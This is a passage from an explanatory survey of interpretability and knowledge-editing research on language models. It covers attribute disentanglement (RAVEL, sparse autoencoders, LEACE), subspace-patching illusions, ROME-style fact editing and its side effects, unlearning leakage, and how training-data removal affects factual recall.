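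This result is worse than it may sound, because swapping the language feature between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so even a subspace with no effect would pass. Only swaps between cities with different languages test whether the subspace can change the answer correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated the language feature partly by discarding information about the language.

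*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) also adapts the Cause and Isolation scores to another kind of knowledge: relations from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how categories relate to one another.

### Do sparse autoencoders separate attributes?

Sparse autoencoders do better when the experimenter chooses their features by testing swaps. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) replaced RAVEL's classifier with a mask trained for both Cause and Isolation. It tested three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates, leaving out difficult ones such as latitude and award year.

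*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a widely used autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B averaged a Disentangle score of 70.6 per cent on this version. That is well above 50 per cent, but a supervised combination of multi-task DAS and a mask reached 87 per cent in SAEBench. The autoencoder's features therefore separate attributes to some extent, though less well than directions that DAS learns for the purpose.

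The best autoencoders in SAEBench were *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features together. Most others become worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grow. One suspected reason is *feature absorption*, which can make an autoencoder entangle attributes that the model keeps separate. For example, an Indian city is always in Asia, so an autoencoder can keep fewer features active by learning one for "India" and another for "Asia, except India". Swapping the "Asia" feature would then leave Mumbai's continent unchanged, while swapping the "India" feature would change both its country and its continent.

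But absorption may not be the main obstacle. *C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduced absorption but left RAVEL scores about the same. Small differences in RAVEL's Cause score may also be noise. When Chanin retested one autoencoder with different random seeds, this score varied so much that two single runs would have to differ by at least 7.5 percentage points to show a reliable difference, compared with 0.4 points for the Disentangle score.

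### Erasing an attribute

All these experiments replace one value with another. *Linear concept erasure* tries to remove the attribute instead. The best-known method, LEACE, comes from Belrose and colleagues' *LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* (2023). It needs a collection of vectors with a label for each, such as the language that each person speaks:

h′ = h − M⁻¹PM(h − μ)

Here *μ* is the average vector, and *M* rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. *P* keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and *M*⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts what *P* keeps.

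After this edit, speakers of every language have the same average vector. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained with a standard loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, then predicts a speaker's language no better than a classifier that ignores the vector. They also proved that no other edit of this linear form achieves this with a smaller average squared distance between the original and edited vectors.

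For a label with two values, the formula becomes

h′ = h − σ · σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and σ is their covariance with the label. Consider an invented population in which the first neuron records birthplace (1 for Poland, −1 for Sweden) and the second records language (1 for Polish, −1 for Swedish). Half the people were born in each country, and 90 per cent speak the language of their birthplace. Then *μ* is (0, 0), the covariance between the two neurons is 0.8, and σ is (0.8, 1). The formula subtracts the language number times (0.8, 1):

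| Born in | Speaks | Share of people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Polish | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Poland | Swedish | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) |
| Sweden | Polish | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) |
| Sweden | Swedish | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) |

For the 90 per cent who fit the pattern, the birthplace signal shrinks to a fifth of its size. Noise of 0.3 could now reverse it, whereas before it would have taken noise of more than 1. Setting the second neuron to zero would have left the birthplace signal unchanged, but a classifier could then have used it to guess the language. LEACE prevents this by removing the part of the signal that predicts language.

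The network stored language and birthplace in separate neurons, so erasing language damaged birthplace only because the two are correlated across people. Such damage therefore doesn't show that a network stores two attributes together.

A nonlinear classifier could also still recover the language exactly, because the four values in the last column are all different. Even the rule "positive means Polish" would be right for 90 per cent of people. Logistic regression doesn't learn this rule because the few exceptions have large values that cancel out the many small ones. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so the guarantee doesn't cover everything they could do with the vector.

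LEACE also removes the attribute from every vector it processes, so it would erase everyone's language, not just Marie Curie's. An experimenter could apply it only at her name, but in this example it would still weaken the record of her birthplace.

### Can a patch work through the wrong pathway?

A subspace patch can change the answer without touching the information that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) made this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. A version of their argument needs only three neurons:

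- The first records the continent, 1 for Europe and −1 for Asia, but later layers ignore it.
- The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but would affect the answer if it changed. This is the *dormant* pathway.
- The third also records the continent, and later layers normally use it.

The network outputs "Europe" if twice the second neuron plus the third is positive, and "Asia" if it is negative. The vector for Paris is (1, 0, 1), which gives 1, and the vector for Tokyo is (−1, 0, −1), which gives −1. Suppose we replace the part of Paris's vector along the diagonal between the first two neurons with the same part of Tokyo's. Paris's vector becomes (0, −1, 1), and the total is −2 + 1 = −1. The network now outputs "Asia", although the third neuron still has its value for Europe.

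The ignored neuron's activation differs between the cities, and patching along the diagonal transfers that difference to the dormant neuron. DAS could easily find this direction, since its training rewards any subspace that produces the right answer. Makelov and colleagues reported real examples in factual recall and in a task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They didn't reject subspace patching altogether, and described a case where it worked after earlier circuit analysis had shown where to look.

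Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that are intuitive and desirable. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

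The reply weakens the claim that such patches are always illusions, but the three-neuron example still shows that a correct answer isn't enough. In 2026, Muratore and Mathis listed the problem as a limitation of their method. RAVEL's Isolation score doesn't solve it, because a patch could change the continent through a dormant pathway without changing the language. Testing on new entities and prompts only helps catch directions that happen to fit the training examples. A better check is to remove the part of the patch that later layers ignore and see whether the effect remains. In the three-neuron example, this leaves a patch along the second neuron, which would do nothing because that neuron is 0 for both cities.

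DAS can also miss attributes that the network encodes nonlinearly. More flexible maps create the opposite problem, because they can find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps achieved perfect interchange accuracy on the task about Mary and John in language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

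A linear search may overlook a real separation, while an unrestricted search can produce one that the network never learned. Muratore and Mathis keep to linear maps for this reason. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

### Separate control and separate storage

Suppose a swap changed Paris's continent every time and never affected the other five attributes tested. This would show that, at one layer and one token, an experimenter can control the continent independently of those five. It wouldn't show that the weights store the facts separately, because earlier layers might compute country and continent together before writing them in different directions. It also wouldn't show whether the swap affected untested attributes, such as the city's mayor or currency.

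A failed swap is even harder to interpret, because the attributes may share directions, the search may have missed the right subspace, or the model may have inferred one attribute from another.

Even a perfect swap replaces the fact about a city's continent instead of deleting it. Deleting it would require a state in which the model favours no continent, and no other city can supply one. A method developed by Muratore and Mathis might produce such a state. They trained a small linear controller along with the subspace, so that they could request any set of probabilities over the possible answers without copying from a second prompt. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 2B, they requested mixtures that no prompt in the data had produced. The average distance between the requested and actual probabilities was 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 without an edit.

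A model with no information about where Paris is would split its answer roughly evenly among the continents. But Muratore and Mathis tested the controller only on multiple-choice questions and addition, so we don't know whether it could erase a city's continent without changing its language.

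## Can one stored fact be edited or deleted from a model's weights?

Permanently changing or deleting a fact stored in a model requires altering its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced *rank-one model editing* (ROME), the best-known method for doing this to a single fact. They developed it on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and researchers still use ROME as a baseline.

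### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model recalls a fact, using a form of activation patching they call *causal tracing*. They added random noise to the name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve an entity's properties when the model processes the last token of its name. This is similar to the first step in Geva and colleagues' later account of recall.

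ROME treats one of these MLP layers as a memory of keys and values. The key *k* is the activity of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name. A matrix *W* turns it into the value *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose an experimenter wants the model to believe that the German footballer Marco Reus is a citizen of Britain:

1. **Find the key.** Average the neurons' activity at the end of his name over 50 short random texts that lead up to it. Call the result *k\**.
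2. **Find the value.** Use gradient descent to find a vector *v\** that makes "Britain" the likely answer when it replaces the layer's output at his name. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Marco Reus is a".
3. **Change the matrix.** Make *W* return *v\** for *k\** while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

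Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions keys commonly use, and its inverse gives less weight to those directions. The method gets its name because the added matrix, an outer product of two vectors, has rank one.

The formula also gives the effect on any other key *k*:

W′k = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

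If another player's key has no overlap with Reus's by this measure, *s* is 0 and his value stays the same. If *s* is 0.2, his value shifts by a fifth as much as Reus's. For Reus, *s* is 1 whatever the question. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and "Marco Reus is married to", the name comes before the relation, so the key at his name can't depend on which relation follows, and the layer outputs *v\** in both cases.

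### One entry for all of an entity's facts

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which editing one fact about a person changed the model's other answers about them. After ROME changed Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model also gave answers related to Britain when asked about his wife. In another example, GPT-2 XL named FC Barcelona as Lionel Messi's club before an edit that made him a native speaker of Chinese, and Shanghai Shenhua after it.

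The key explains only part of this. The search for *v\** rewards any vector that produces "Britain", and the penalty covers only the prompt "Marco Reus is a". In principle, *v\** could hold the new citizenship in directions that matter only to questions about citizenship, but a vector that makes Reus British in every respect could do as well in the search.

CounterFact, the benchmark that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, was poorly suited to finding this problem. Its specificity questions keep the relation and change the entity, so after an edit to which country Paris is in, a question would be about which country Marseille is in.

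Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured the damage in GPT-J. They edited one fact at a time, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, and then asked about an unrelated property, such as its colour. The model passed if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the answer introduced by the edit. It passed 79.7 per cent of these tests before editing and 11.9 per cent after editing with ROME. An edited model would give the tower's colour as "New York". Two later methods based on ROME also left the pass rate low. It was 17.4 per cent after MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can make many edits at once, and 27.7 per cent after PMET.

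Part of the damage came through attention heads, although ROME doesn't change their weights. After an edit, some heads in the middle and upper layers attended much more to the edited name. The larger the shift in attention, the more probable the wrong answer was, with a correlation of 0.62. When Wang and colleagues restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the edited answer fell by 54 per cent on one kind of test question and 90 per cent on another. The edit therefore seems to make the entity's vector attract too much attention, and it may also overwrite the entity's other attributes. Excess attention is the more hopeful explanation, because a gentler edit could avoid it, whereas overlapping storage would interfere with any edit. A penalty on shifts in attention during editing improved the scores considerably, with almost no loss in the success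 of the edits.

The shared key causes a different problem when an experimenter changes two facts about the same person. After the first edit, the matrix returns *v₁* for Reus's key. The second edit uses nearly the same key, so it overwrites *v₁* with *v₂*. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a benchmark of 4,503 entities with about five facts each. In a sequence of edits, the first survived much less well if the last concerned the same entity. The keys for two edits to one entity had a cosine similarity close to 1, as the explanation requires. ROME, MEMIT and PMET all had this weakness. Three other methods were hardly affected, but they were less effective at editing overall.

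### Editing at the relation instead

Liu and colleagues looked for a better place to edit by repeating causal tracing with noise added to the words that express the relation. In GPT-2 XL, restoring activations at the last of these words raised the probability of the right answer by 2.23 percentage points, averaged over layers. Restoring them at any other position raised it by at most 0.06 points. The difference is less surprising given that the last word of the relation was also the last word of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

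Through the first 36 of the model's 48 layers, the vector there favoured more and more words that fit the relation, such as the names of countries for citizenship. Blocking the MLP layers reduced this effect far more than blocking attention did.

Their editing method, RETS, therefore takes its key from the last word of the relation, in layer 36. By then the vector has information about both "is a citizen of" and Reus. But the relation dominates, so a plain rank-one edit at this position would change many other people's citizenship too. RETS counters this with a set of keys, K_r, from prompts about other entities:

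W′ = W + Λ((C + K_rK_rᵀ)⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here the enlarged matrix also replaces *C* in Λ. The added term gives less weight to directions that Reus's key shares with other people's keys, so the edit depends more on what is particular to him.

To evaluate the method, Liu and colleagues added a measure of *relation specificity* to CounterFact. It is the share of unrelated facts about the edited entity for which the model still assigns a higher probability to the original answer than to the inserted one. The table shows their results as percentages.

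| Model and method | Edit succeeds | Reworded prompts | Same relation, other entities | Same entity, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without K_r | 100 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-J, RETS without K_r | 100 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |

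RETS raised relation specificity by 37 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, 35 in GPT-J and 30 in Llama-2 7B. But its edits carried over less well to reworded prompts and did more damage to facts about other entities, and the edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J wrote less fluently. Without the extra constraint, the damage to facts about other entities was severe. Neither the name nor the relation is unique to the fact being edited, so an edit keyed to the name spreads to Reus's other relations, and an edit keyed to the relation spreads to other people.

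Relation specificity is also a lenient measure. An edited model that named the wrong woman as Reus's wife would still pass as long as it ranked his real wife above "Britain". Scores also depend on the facts tested. ROME scored 48.5 per cent on GPT-J here and 11.9 per cent in Wang and colleagues' test, which used the same rule for passing but different facts.

### Facts that ought to change

An edit to one fact should sometimes change others. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, the language spoken there should change too. Likewise, if an edit gives someone a new mother, her other children should become that person's siblings.

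In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests how editing one fact affects related facts. For each of 54 relations, they listed the relations that depend on it. The list for "mother" includes siblings, aunts and uncles. The benchmark uses logical rules to work out what the dependent facts should be after an edit. It tests relation specificity by checking only the entity's remaining facts, which should not change. Other questions test whether the model can combine the new fact with facts it already had, such as the profession of a newly added sibling.

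These lists are hard to get right, even for simple family relations. One of the benchmark's rules derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, so "mother" depends on "sibling". Yet the paper uses the mother of the musician Prince as an example of a fact that should stay fixed when an edit gives him a new sibling.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. In GPT-2 XL, ROME preserved on average only 37.6 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same, and got only 26.5 per cent of the logical consequences right. MEMIT did slightly better, at 39.1 and 29.0 per cent.

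In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA 7B, the model gave its original answer in only 20.5 per cent of cases, answers such as "unknown" in 45 per cent, and something wrong or irrelevant in the rest.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than changing the weights. For well-known entities, LLaMA 7B then preserved 78.0 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 20.6 per cent after ROME. The model can evidently keep many of an entity's facts separate when the change is in the prompt. But the old fact stays in the weights, so this method can't delete it.

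### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing barely predicted how well ROME could edit a fact in a given layer. Meng and colleagues had used tracing to choose the layer for ROME, and the success of their edits had seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the 2023 paper compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME could rewrite the fact in that layer. In layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

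One reason is that ROME rarely fails. Its average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The result matters for deletion for the same reason. If an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds little sign of the old answer, its success doesn't show that the old fact was stored in that layer or that it has been erased. The new vector may outweigh the old fact without removing it.

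Hase and colleagues also tried other editing goals, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to success for only one goal, restoring the right answer after noise had obscured the name. That task closely resembles tracing, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results.

Later work supports a limited role for tracing. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented facts. Activation patching pointed to the first of the model's six blocks at the entity's name, and ROME worked best there. Patching was a poorer guide to fine-tuning, which preserved the model's other knowledge better when it changed the last blocks. Tracing may therefore help with one editing method but not another, and it may be more useful for choosing a token than for choosing a layer. RETS improved relation specificity by moving the edit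 from the name to the relation, a choice that Hase and colleagues didn't test when they compared layers.

### From replacing a fact to deleting it

An experimenter who replaces a fact has to update its consequences. Deletion poses the reverse problem of finding everything from which the model could infer the fact again.

Invented facts make this easier to study because researchers know everything the model has learned. Iofinova and Alistarh gave each of 120,000 entities a random attribute for each of six relations, and trained a 31-million-parameter model until it got 95 per cent of the facts right. Changing one fact was easy, since fine-tuning could do it and leave nearly everything else intact, and ROME failed about 5 per cent of the time.

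Removing a whole relation was much harder. The researchers counted a relation as forgotten when the model gave the same attribute for every entity, which keeps its sentences grammatical but is still a kind of replacement. Fine-tuning could do this, but the model's accuracy on its other knowledge fell to between 70 and 80 per cent. The drop surprised them, because the model could have kept all its facts and learned only to give one fixed answer whenever a question named that relation.

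In a second data set, two relations always had matching values, like two ways of stating one fact. When ROME changed the first, the second also changed 90 per cent of the time. Those changes count as damage if the goal is to alter only the first relation, but if the goal is to remove the information, the other 10 per cent of cases are leaks. Full fine-tuning to forget the first relation barely changed the second, so anyone could have recovered the deleted values by asking about the second.

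A third data set contained chains such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed the model's answer about where she lived. The model had apparently memorised her home as a separate fact instead of inferring it, which helps when editing one fact in isolation but is bad for deletion.

The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Iofinova and Alistarh recount that after one attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, auditors could still extract much of the knowledge with creative questions. In another case, researchers recovered "unlearned" knowledge by translating the prompts into another language.

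*Unlearning* methods train a model to stop producing chosen information, and they usually target the examples that someone has asked to delete. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* that this is too narrow. Suppose a company wants its model to forget that Acme plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million. If the model remembers from another document that Acme's largest investment this year is worth about $850 million, it can still reveal the price.

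Khan and colleagues' method connects training examples that share an entity, a relation or an answer, that are similar in meaning, or that would change the model's weights in similar ways during training. It spreads a score along these connections from the examples to be deleted, so that an example with many strong connections to them scores highly. It then applies a weaker form of unlearning to the top-scoring neighbours. For comparison, they ran the same unlearning procedure on only the examples to be deleted.

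They then tried to recover the deleted information with direct questions, paraphrases, sentences to complete, other names for the entity, questions about related facts, and inverted questions that give the answer and ask for the entity. The table shows *leakage*, the share of these prompts that produced an answer close in meaning to the deleted information. The first figure in each cell is for unlearning only the requested examples, and the second is for unlearning their neighbours as well. TOFU is a collection of questions about invented authors, and PISTOL is a set of interconnected facts.

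| Model and data | Whole answer deleted | Whole entity deleted | Part of an answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, TOFU | 93% → 47% | 96% → 55% | 100% → 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TOFU | 94% → 13% | 25% → 16% | 94% → 87% |
| GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL | 56% → 7% | 26% → 5% | 41% → 29% |

Including the neighbours helped in every case. For whole answers on TOFU with GPT-2 Medium, it helped most against inverted questions, where leakage fell by 55 percentage points. The test in the last column is closest to deleting one relational fact, because the model has to lose one piece of information in an answer and keep the rest. With neighbours included, leakage was highest in that column for all three rows.

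On TOFU, unlearning only the requested examples also left GPT-2 Medium with almost none of the information it should have kept from the same answers. It scored 1.3 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording, compared with 61.3 when the neighbours were included. The tests measured only the models' responses to a fixed set of prompts, so even low leakage doesn't show that a fact has left the weights.

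### Facts kept in a database

Another approach keeps facts out of the weights from the start. *Limited memory language models* learn during training to look facts up in an external database, where each fact is a separate entry. Deleting an entry requires no retraining and leaves other facts about the same entity in place.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether a model could still produce facts after they were deleted. They asked about each fact under three conditions: with the full database, with the fact and all its known rewordings deleted, and with the fact deleted and the database switched off. A right answer in the last condition would have to come from the weights, and this happened in only 0.11 per cent of 12,228 tests.

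More facts survived when the database stayed on, because the model found similar entries that led to the same answer. For example, if someone deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for the seat of the US government still leads to Washington. The researchers built databases that made the model more or less likely to find the same answer through another entry.

| Database | Right answers before deletion | Right answers after deletion |
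|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | About 46% | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under other names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Added entries with the same entity but another answer | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Added entries with the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

The models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly even with the full database, so the figures in the last column understate how much survived. In the worst case, accuracy after deletion was about two-fifths of what it had been before. Related facts cause problems here as they do in unlearning, but an administrator can search a database for them, and nobody can yet reliably search a model's weights for them. Raeesi and Roed audited only the deleted facts, so they didn't show that the model still answered equally well about the entity's other properties.

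### Models that never read the fact

A stored fact is gone when the model answers questions about it no better than a model trained without it. The model trained without it may still answer correctly by guessing or inference. Several studies have built models for this comparison by removing text before training. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that removing documents relevant to a fact consistently made models less likely to learn it, but did not always prevent it.

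Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. They removed every sentence that named both the entity and its attribute, as well as sentences that named only one of them, unless that name was very common. Among facts with enough support in Wikipedia for a model to learn, removing these sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. With another large collection of text, accuracy fell from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent.

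The small drop is the net result of larger losses and gains. By these figures, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong but got about 160 others right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove competing answers. A model trained on less text about Warsaw, for instance, is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the losses and gains may also be due to chance, since the two models were given their training text in different orders.

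About 400 facts survived the filtering. The filter may have missed some mentions, or the model may have inferred the answers from related text. Sindlinger and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they estimated which training sentences had most influenced the full model's answers. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent named only one of the two entities and 19 per cent named both.

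Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad removal directly in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training an English model on Persian text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts with five possible answers each. They chose plausible wrong answers, such as a country's largest city in place of its capital.

| Persian training text | Right answers in Persian |
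|---|---|
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both entity and attribute | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the entity | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | 26.0% |

Removing unrelated text made no real difference, so the drop in the third row comes from the missing information, not the smaller amount of text. Some of the remaining right answers could have come from the model's knowledge of English, so Oji and colleagues looked at the facts that each model got wrong in English. For these facts, removing the sentences that named both the entity and the attribute lowered accuracy in Persian only from 32.1 to 30.1 per cent. They suspect that the models learned the facts from longer passages in which one sentence names the entity and another names the attribute.

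Removing every mention of the entity lowered accuracy on these facts to 24.4 per cent, about the same as with no Persian training. This was the most effective removal, but it also deleted everything else about the entity from the Persian text.
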